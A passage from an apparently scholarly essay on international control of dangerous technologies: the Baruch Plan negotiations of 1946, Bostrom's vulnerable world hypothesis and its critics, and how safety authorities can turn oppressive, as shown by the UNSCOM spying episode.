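- seizing the Authority's plants or property, or those it had licensed
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities
- running dangerous projects without a licence or in breach of one

Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto sanctions. Because a bomb could fall before the Council finished debating, Baruch wanted them to give up the veto, but only over atomic violations.

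Baruch also settled when the Americans would disarm, which the consultants had left to negotiation. He said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the controls were working and the penalties were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he shifted responsibility for mining and refining towards private industry, while the Authority kept control of whatever might endanger world security. They also count an early survey of Soviet uranium among the plan's central elements. The survey would have revealed Soviet secrets before the Americans had given up anything comparable, and the Americans could then have abandoned the process. The consultants before him had also wanted to begin with raw materials, because an authority cannot control uranium it does not know about.

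Some Americans thought trying to remove the veto was pointless. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that once a country had broken the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, including by going to war. He was right that a UN veto could not stop them, but it still mattered for legitimacy, because without it a majority could declare the Soviet Union an international criminal and attack it with the UN's approval.

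### The Soviet proposal and the order of steps

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech. He proposed a convention that would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones within three months after it took effect. A breach would be a crime against humanity, although each country would set the penalties in its own law. One committee under the Security Council would organise exchanges of scientific information, and another would make sure that members kept the agreement. The Council's permanent members would keep their veto.

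| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| Punishment | Other nations decide how to respond | Swift penalties for listed offences | National laws, and Security Council sanctions |
| Veto over sanctions | Not discussed | Abolished for atomic violations | Kept |
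| American bombs | Go at a stage still to be negotiated | Go once controls are working | Go within three months |

Each side wanted the other to take the first dangerous step. If the Americans destroyed their bombs before any controls existed, they would have no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. If the Soviet Union admitted surveyors first, it would show a rival with atomic bombs where to aim them. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

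The order of steps proved to be a large part of the problem, although the consultants had treated it as a separate matter that would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether it would work. Smaller, simultaneous steps by both sides might have helped, but the two sides had such different things to give up that it was hard to judge which steps were equal.

According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, a press report from August 1946, Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since no inspection could guarantee peace. The consultants might have agreed about the limits of inspection, but they had concluded that the world needed something stronger. Gromyko concluded instead that the world had to depend on cooperation and on countries keeping their treaties.

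### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of an agreement, and that both governments then negotiated mainly for propaganda. Cables from Stalin's papers, published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he closely supervised the Soviet side. In October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position on this point. Two days later Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

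The two sides' stated positions were now closer, but they still disagreed about the veto. On 5 December Baruch submitted his final recommendations, and Gromyko (1946) sent the text to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. Under the recommendations, the Authority's representatives would have unhindered access for inspections, and the permanent members would agree not to use the veto to protect a violator. At the end of the month, ten of the commission's 12 members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

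Gromyko explained his objections in a February 1947 speech to the UN Security Council, reproduced in its *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He accused the United States of seeking a monopoly and of continuing to make bombs to apply political pressure. He accepted that the control body could decide some matters by majority vote, including in its inspections, but not sanctions. He complained that lifting the veto meant assuming from the start that the great powers might violate the agreement. That assumption was reasonable, since they were the countries best able to build a bomb.

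Talks continued into 1948, although *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. In January 1952 the UN General Assembly replaced its Atomic Energy Commission with a Disarmament Commission. The American and Soviet stockpiles together grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

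### Whether the fear of a Western majority was a pretext

Skobeltsyn expected that any international organisation controlling atomic energy would be "in reality, probably… American". The voting figures support his view. The commission had just voted ten to nothing for an American plan. In February 1947, Poland was the only other member of the 11-member Security Council on which the Soviet Union could rely. Without the veto, seven votes would have been enough for sanctions.

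Baruch's list of offences made this more serious. Whether a country has a bomb is fairly clear, but "wilful interference" with the Authority could be interpreted very broadly. If the Soviet Union had turned surveyors away from a closed military district that had nothing to do with uranium, a hostile majority could have called this a crime, and the plan called for immediate punishment. Wallace warned Truman that inspections could also help the United States plan a preventive attack.

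Communists were not alone in this suspicion. Before the war, British and American internationalists had wanted to put air power under international control. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that many of their proposals for a global force really meant putting particular countries' armed services, notably the proposer's own, under an international flag. *The Economist* supported the general idea but was wary of French ambitions in such schemes. The Soviet Union raised the possibility of an international air force in 1944, at the conference that planned the UN, so it did not object to every kind of international force.

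The Western majority in the UN did not last, because dozens of newly independent countries joined over the next two decades. But a government deciding in 1946 whether to give up its chance to build a bomb could not have counted on that.

There is also good evidence that the objection was a pretext. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and he firmly opposed admitting foreign inspectors. His change of language in November answered an American debating point and did not slow the programme. Forty years later, the Wilson Center reports, Gromyko said he was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned the bomb project. Such a late recollection may be unreliable, but it fits what Stalin was doing at the time.

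The objection was therefore sound, and it was also convenient for Stalin. A fairer voting rule would probably not have changed his answer. But a Soviet leader who sincerely wanted international control would still have had reason to ask for one, and the Americans would have found it hard to provide, because a veto that protects a country from a biased majority also protects it when it has cheated. An independent court to establish the facts, or a rule requiring some votes from each camp, might have reduced the danger on both sides but would not have removed it, because somebody would still have had to choose the judges, and a bloc that voted together could still have shielded its members.

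### Russell and the threat of war

Some people in the West wanted to coerce the Soviet Union. In 1949 the American military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or see its atomic plants bombed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, also wanted the United States to threaten war while it still had its nuclear monopoly, as part of a plan for world peace. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a man who heard Russell speak and remembered him calling for a nuclear attack. This difference matters because someone who favours a threat may hope never to carry it out.

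As this listener recalled it, Russell argued that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, and that history showed it and the United States would then fight sooner or later. He said that this war would be far worse than either world war, and that the United States could prevent it only by attacking before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

No such war followed, but the world may have been lucky, so this does not refute the argument. On a simple count of lives, an early war would be the lesser evil if the later one would kill ten times as many people and had more than a one in ten chance of happening. Nobody in 1948 could be sure the chance was smaller than that. The argument also assumes that an attack would have worked, which is more doubtful. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later, and its planners did not know where many of the important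 targets were. Zaidi and Dafoe think Soviet forces would probably have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They roughly estimate millions of Soviet deaths, and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies.

A successful threat would have achieved the same aim without an attack. But Stalin might have doubted that a war-weary American public would let its government carry out the threat. If he had refused, the United States would have had to fight or back down, and backing down would have given him even more reason to hurry to build a bomb.

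If the threat of bombing had made the Soviet Union join, the authority would have been just what Skobeltsyn feared. The Soviet government would have had every reason to evade the controls, and only American force could have kept it in. Yet the Baruch Plan required the United States to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The United States could hardly have kept that promise and still had the means to compel obedience. It might also have had to repeat the threat against other countries, including friendly ones. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

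An authority founded this way might still have prevented an arms race. But it would have rested on one state's military superiority, and the other members would have had no obvious way to correct that state if it misused its position.

### Why the plan failed, and whether another could succeed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. Stalin wanted a bomb. Many American officials thought the American bomb was the only thing protecting Europe from the Red Army, and hoped it would also give them leverage in diplomacy. Some supporters of international control, including Baruch, backed it only on terms that required no substantial American compromise. The two governments were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran.

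Many in Washington were not very worried about an arms race either, because they expected to win it. Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Secrecy made such mistakes hard to correct. One American war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how small the stockpile was. Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that would let the Soviet Union build a bomb if it leaked. Scientists tried, with little success, to explain that the basic science was already public and that the hard part was industrial. They also spent much of 1946 fighting over who should control atomic energy inside the United States, which left them less time to examine the international plan.

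Better officials could have avoided some of this, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that would have been enough. They point to a dilemma that competence cannot remove, which is that inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. The Americans needed to know whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, and it is hard to imagine a way to find out that Stalin would not have seen as a threat to his survival. Zaidi and Dafoe think control might have succeeded in other circumstances, but these are remote. For example, Stalin might have died in 1945 and left more accommodating successors, or the two powers might have been equal in both nuclear and conventional strength, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.

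Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless find it remarkable that the plan got as far as it did. A proposal that would have seemed absurd a few years earlier became the official policy of the country with the most to lose from it. They attribute this to a frightening new technology, a terrible war that had discredited ordinary politics, and scientists influential enough to be heard. This history is some evidence that governments will consider a strong common authority when they are frightened enough, and strong evidence that such an offer is likely to fail when the weaker side distrusts the stronger and believes it can catch up.

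The episode is much weaker evidence about rivals who start out equal, or who negotiate before either has the weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American. Because there were so many obstacles at once, nobody can tell whether removing one or two would have changed the result. Conditions in 1946 were also favourable in ways that may not recur. Few countries were involved, uranium ore seemed scarce, and everybody had seen what the weapon did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

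Nations never agreed to create the Atomic Development Authority, so whether it would have worked is unknown. Nobody found out whether its staff would have stayed loyal to it, or whether balancing its plants among nations would have deterred seizures. Nations instead carried on dangerous atomic work themselves. The consultants had rejected this alternative, writing that it made the chances of safeguarding the future "hopeless". In 1957, nations founded the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect plants that it did not own.

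## The argument that some technologies cannot be survived without global governance

The 1946 plan relied on the scarcity of uranium. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines a bomb that needs no scarce material, a case he calls "easy nukes". In this scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

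Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If he convinces the American government to ban nuclear physics, some of the dismissed physicists will guess the reason. Scientists abroad will make the discovery themselves. The government could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version of the scenario, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, and the police may execute anyone they find with forbidden materials. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Nobody could have known this before physicists did the research.

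### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since he sees little sign of careful policy.

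The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the population is now about 1.2 billion people, and is more than twice the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks the danger of a lesser catastrophe would also outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies.

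The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world. It has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states think their vital security is at stake.
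- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The argument from the hypothesis to global governance then runs as follows:

1. If people keep inventing, they may well find a technology that would devastate civilisation under present conditions.
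2. They cannot realistically stop inventing, and it would be a disaster if they did.
3. They cannot change human motives enough to remove the danger.
4. Narrower precautions, such as secrecy and control of materials, work against some technologies but not others.
5. Extremely effective policing and strong global governance would together protect against most of them.
6. The possibility of such a technology is therefore a reason to develop both.

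### Policing individuals and governing states

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. "Easy nukes" is an example of Type-1, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause devastation with it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people today. They would not need to cooperate, because hundreds of them could each destroy a city alone. A technology that does more damage per attack can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small atomic bomb, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions.

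In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, each superpower could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because its rival could not find all its submarines. If submarines had instead been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have destroyed the other side and survived fairly well. Each government might then have attacked out of fear that the other was about to. A bomb that might ignite the atmosphere is another example, and Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligence could put its leading developer in a similar position.

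In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C, a disaster that no single driver or factory could cause.

Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger in a technology that even perfectly coordinated people would use, because they would believe it was worth using. For example, a physics experiment might turn ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroy the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but their calculations could contain mistakes.

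| Type | Example | Who does the damage | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | A few individuals or small groups | Policing of individuals in every country |
| Type-2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states | Authority over states |
| Type-2b | Worse global warming | Very many people with ordinary motives | Authority over states, which then enforce ordinary rules |
| Type-0 | Strange matter | Well-meaning people who miscalculate | More caution, and a way to restrain less careful rivals |

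Policing individuals and having authority over states cannot replace each other. A government that could watch all its citizens would still have reason to launch a first strike if it could do so safely. Better control at home might even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A world body that had disarmed every army might not notice one man making a weapon with a battery and a sheet of glass. For global warming, governments would need to agree on limits, but they could enforce them without closely watching individuals, by fining polluters afterwards and tolerating a few who escaped.

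Weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make would require both kinds of control, because a single lax country would endanger everyone. Bostrom says that if one release of a germ could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to refuse to monitor its citizens, even if its constitution guaranteed them privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates.

### Why not stop inventing, or change what people want?

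Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, and establishing either extremely effective policing or effective global governance. He finds the first two useful but insufficient.

Stopping technological development altogether would mean stopping almost all inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He would still discourage particular lines of research, such as separating uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs that are easier to make. More generally, he wants researchers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a principle he calls differential technological development. Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) adds that altruism should not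 be the only motive for doing this. Markets supply too little safety because its benefits go to everyone, and he suggests considering a tax on dangerous AI. But even a successful policy of this kind may only delay the danger, and it does not help if a weapon remains much easier to develop than any defence against it.

Changing motives works poorly against easily made weapons because a few attackers may be enough. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to use such a weapon, would reduce the danger by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. Suppose 8,000 people are willing, and the number needed is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Cutting the number of willing people to 4,000 would save civilisation only if the number needed was between 4,000 and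 8,000, which is about 8 per cent of the cases in which 8,000 attackers would have been enough.

Greater altruism would also do little to prevent a harm to which everyone contributes. Suppose a product saves each user a small share of income, but devastates civilisation if half the world uses it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half of humanity. If people became so altruistic that it took a saving of 2 per cent to tempt that many, the change would protect civilisation only from products that save between 1 and 2 per cent. Altruism would help more when only a few governments are involved. Two rivals who felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do would not be tempted to strike first, even if they could do so safely.

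More specific precautions can fail too. Secrecy fails when others can rediscover the secret, controlling materials fails when they are widely available, and the threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

### The surveillance thought experiment

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what effective policing of individuals might require. It is named after a prison design in which guards can watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose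 the Orwellian names to remind readers how rulers could use such a system.

He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. It might save money by nearly eliminating many crimes. But he concedes that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to suppress unpopular ways of life. People who knew that everything they said was on record might become guarded and bland. A world government could also be captured by a harmful ideology. It would be more remote from its people than national governments are, and its bureaucracy might stop serving them.

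Bostrom doubts there would be time to establish global governance after a black ball appears. During the Cold War, both sides knew that nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have saved a great deal of money by disarming. Yet the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, and decades of negotiation produced only limited cuts. A destructive technology that individuals could use might leave much less time. If a blogger explained how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, governments might have only days or hours to respond.

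They could therefore build a surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom accepts that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of oppression ready to be switched on. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use, and showing officials only the information they need. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. After attackers had destroyed a few cities, for example, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This argument is reasonable if a panic is likely. If no black ball ever appears, though, building the system will have created a risk of tyranny for no benefit.

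### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He explicitly does not judge the overall balance of reasons. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's practical suggestions are much milder than the thought experiment. Governments could track dangerous biological materials and run background checks on staff in some laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so people would not need their own DNA synthesis machines. Governments could also strengthen the treaty that bans biological weapons. He thinks it may be prudent to start with such measures, but warns that they cover only some dangers and that general protection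 may require fundamental changes.

Readers have often taken Bostrom to recommend more than he does. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claimed he believed that even a small credence in the hypothesis would require continuous surveillance of everyone on earth. When a reader objected that Bostrom does not claim this, the essay's author admitted to having been "a little sloppy". The mistake is partly understandable, because the summary of Bostrom's paper states that civilisation would need worldwide, real-time surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with easily made weapons of mass destruction.

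That claim concerns what full protection would take, and leaves open whether full protection is worth its drawbacks. Bostrom says that the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who thinks it 5 per cent likely should therefore give the reason about a tenth of the weight they would give it at 50 per cent, although the drawbacks of surveillance would be the same in both cases.

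### Whether such technologies exist

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a blog post about an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He has seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of lethality and found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar. The most powerful weapons also need large teams to support them.

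This is good evidence against a gradual drift towards easy nukes, but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery. Suppose people have made a billion inventions, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being a black ball. They would have had a 37 per cent chance of getting this far, so their survival would be unsurprising. Yet their chance of surviving the next 3 billion inventions would be only 5 per cent. The record would look the same if there were no black balls.

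Nielsen argues that people are bad at guessing which dangers nature allows. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Nobody there has seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most flames. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so a chemist who learned to make a spark and a little oxygen might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this example.

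Such a disaster could be easy to cause even though nature has never caused one by accident. Natural processes arrange matter at random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements. A scientist who understands the subject can look for the dangerous ones directly.

None of this shows that a black ball that individuals could use is likely. The case for a Type-2a vulnerability requires less speculation, because nuclear weapons already come close to creating one. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, although scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low. Bostrom also notes that better sensors, drones and AI are making it harder for states with small arsenals to be sure they could retaliate.

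### Whether defences would keep up

Whether a technology is a black ball depends partly on what else people have invented. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much less dangerous in a city that has firefighters, building codes and fireproof materials. Similarly, the harm a germ can do depends on people's immunity. As a rival to Bostrom's hypothesis, Nielsen proposes the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which is roughly that people are extremely unlikely to gain abilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under present conditions. He does not claim that it is true, and although he believed it for most of his life, he now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously.

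*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* is more confident about defences, arguing that excellent vaccines, protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system could stop an engineered pandemic without any surveillance. If most dangerous inventions have an antidote, faster progress in many fields would shorten the time people live without one.

A reader replied that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it. An attacker may need to release a germ only once, while a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time. The essay's author answered by requiring an antidote to be cheap enough. Against a virus that costs $5 per infection, it might have to be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. Antidotes defined this way would work, but it is much less obvious that every dangerous invention has one. A cheap vaccine can also arrive too late, because making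 it and giving it to people takes time even when money is plentiful.

The same reader suggested another use for defences. If the danger is temporary, a few activities might need unusually strict surveillance only until protection is in place. Bostrom's account allows for this, since it says a period of vulnerability ends when people can afford to prevent unacceptable damage. A temporary system would restrict freedom much less than a permanent one, provided its operators gave it up.

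Another critic of the essay pointed out that protective equipment has, by definition, failed to make a black ball safe. The hope for better defences is therefore a reason to think black balls are rare, but it does not help in deciding what to do about one that exists.

### Whether enough people want mass destruction

Most violent groups want things such as land, money or power, which they could not enjoy if civilisation collapsed. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer, and many are probably incompetent. Bostrom's figure of one in a million is only a guess.

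How much the true figure matters depends on the weapon. If it were one in a billion, there would be about eight such people in the world. They could hardly destroy hundreds of cities with home-made atomic bombs, but one of them might be enough to release a germ that killed billions. Attackers' incompetence would also protect people less as the technology became easier to use. Bostrom notes that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and thinks they would probably have used them. Their failure is some evidence that the weapons were difficult to get.

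Someone who is confident that almost nobody wants to cause destruction has a good reason to reject universal surveillance. They can still accept the case for an authority over states, because safe first strikes and global warming can happen even if nobody wants destruction.

### Whether governance is the greater hazard

Bostrom writes little about the dangers of strong governance because he thinks people already know them well. Hanson objects that anyone who looks to the future for new benefits of governance should look equally hard for new harms. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that a world government might decay, destroy civilisation deliberately or forbid people to settle other planets. He also fears that planning around extreme and unlikely scenarios leads to bad policy, because it is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against one that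 calls for less. His priority is to find better methods of governing that keep the benefits and reduce the harms.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* disputes a different step in the argument, the assumption that a government able to prevent catastrophes would want to. Nearly every country, for example, subsidises its farmers because a small and politically active group benefits, even though economists have long known that the subsidies are wasteful. A world state with total surveillance could stay rich without stopping pandemics, and might even start one to keep its position. It would also have reason to develop dangerous weapons to stay ahead of its own subjects.

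One reader of the essay defended Bostrom by noting that he says only that "effective" global governance would make the solution trivial, and that people sometimes fail to adopt trivial solutions. This is a fair reading, but it makes Bostrom's claim less useful. Nobody knows how to build a global institution that reliably uses its power well, so the realistic comparison is between present dangers and an institution that might fail. Bostrom adds in a note that rulers with an automated police force and robot workers could kill much of their own population without facing a revolt or an economic collapse. He thinks such rulers would often have less reason to do so, since they could hold power and grow rich anyway.

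In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who would decide that humanity was in danger. They warn that measures taken in humanity's name might serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", and that a security elite from already powerful countries might run them. They add that officials can use a distant, uncertain risk to justify emergency powers much more widely than they could use an immediate threat.

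The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2024), in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that Bostrom's measures become more severe only as the threat grows. This answers the charge that Bostrom would impose the Panopticon whatever the danger, but not the question of who would measure the threat. The people who measured it might gain power by exaggerating it.

Nielsen suspects there are ways to avoid Bostrom's surveillance state, but he asks whether better design could make surveillance acceptable. He proposes research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have today. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, some of them mathematical. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems were designed with little outside oversight, because this suggests there are many improvements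 to try. He observes that Apple knows more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done people relatively little harm. But Apple, as he says, does not have the power of life and death over him, whereas a global authority with its own police might.

### Fewer attackers, or a map of dangerous inventions

Ćirković proposes two other ways to reduce the danger. One is to study what makes people want to destroy civilisation. He suggests that totalitarian rule creates many such people, either by teaching them to despise human life or by making its victims despair of humanity. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, gradually expanding surveillance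 could create more of the people it is meant to catch.

A novel can suggest this mechanism without showing how common it is. Bostrom's arithmetic also implies that changing the number of willing attackers changes the danger only slightly. Halving the number from 8,000 to 4,000 reduces the danger by about 8 per cent, and doubling it to 16,000 increases the danger by about the same amount. A surveillance system that caught most attackers could still reduce the danger from them, even if it had created some of them.

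Ćirković also proposes identifying dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. He thinks Bostrom's urn metaphor treats invention too much as a game of chance. Engineers develop technologies step by step from what they already have, so researchers could map possible inventions and how each depends on others, then identify the dangerous lines of development and avoid them. Ćirković admits that such a map would be enormously complex, but points out that experts have wrongly called many technical projects impossible.

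A partial map seems feasible, and Bostrom's warning about laser separation of uranium is a small piece of one. But a map of black balls would also help anyone looking for one. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told an interviewer there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but refused to describe it. Another physicist read the interview and worked out a design. Whoever made the map would therefore have to keep parts of it secret, which would make their judgements hard for outsiders to check.

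Somebody would also have to stop people and states from following the dangerous branches, including states that expected to gain an advantage from them. That would still require an authority over states, but one with a reliable map could limit itself to monitoring a short list of activities. It would protect people only from the dangers the map's makers had foreseen.

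## How an authority created for safety could become oppressive

An authority that monitored only a short list of dangerous activities would still need inspectors, secret files and some way to make people obey, all of which could serve other purposes.

### What counts as oppression

Inspectors who are allowed to enter any laboratory in the world are powerful, and they might close a harmless one by mistake. They become oppressive if they close laboratories because of which political party the owners support.

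As Fang explains in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, Immanuel Kant calls a government despotic when the people who carry out the laws also make them, because they can then change any law to suit the case in front of them. Such a ruler treats "the public will as his private will". A despot can be one person or a crowd, and Kant thought that a democracy without a separate executive was bound to be despotic. By this definition, an authority is despotic if the people under it have no settled law to protect them, whatever its rulers' motives.

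### Capture by the strongest member

An international body usually starts without its own spies, satellites or laboratories. It borrows them from its members, and the strongest member has the most to lend. The borrowed staff may still answer to their own government, which can then use the body's access for its own purposes. This happened with the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), set up in 1991 to verify the destruction of Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons.

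UNSCOM's cameras eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi arms plants and research sites. At first inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad through radio relay stations. According to Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, a Washington Post report based on documents and unnamed officials, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence agents, and they hid antennas inside. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Such messages travel in narrow beams from hilltop to hilltop, so aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting them, but the agents had put some of the relays near important points in the Iraqi network.

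The messages helped American military planners but had little to do with forbidden weapons. Washington told neither Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, nor his Australian successor, Richard Butler. The CIA did tell their American deputy, to help keep headquarters staff from interfering. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American colonel, clashed repeatedly with the system's designer, who would say little about his work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

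American agencies were already eavesdropping on Iraq's efforts to hide its weapons, with the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. As Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* points out, the antenna operation was different because UNSCOM did not know about it and it collected information outside UNSCOM's mandate. One official told Gellman that the agencies had not wanted to "rely on a multinational body" that might change how it worked. The agencies had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections and accepted it.

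Ekeus doubted the story, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. A White House spokesman told CBS News (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*) that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed. Officials also declined to repeat their earlier denial that they had placed agents on the inspection teams.

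Iraq had complained for years that unfriendly powers were using UN weapons inspectors as cover for spying. UNSCOM and the United States replied that Iraq's concealment of weapons made intrusive inspections necessary. Gellman suggests that both sides were right. Iraq stopped admitting inspectors in December 1998, after American and British bombing. Arms Control Today said that the first round of reports about the spying, in early 1999, might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility.

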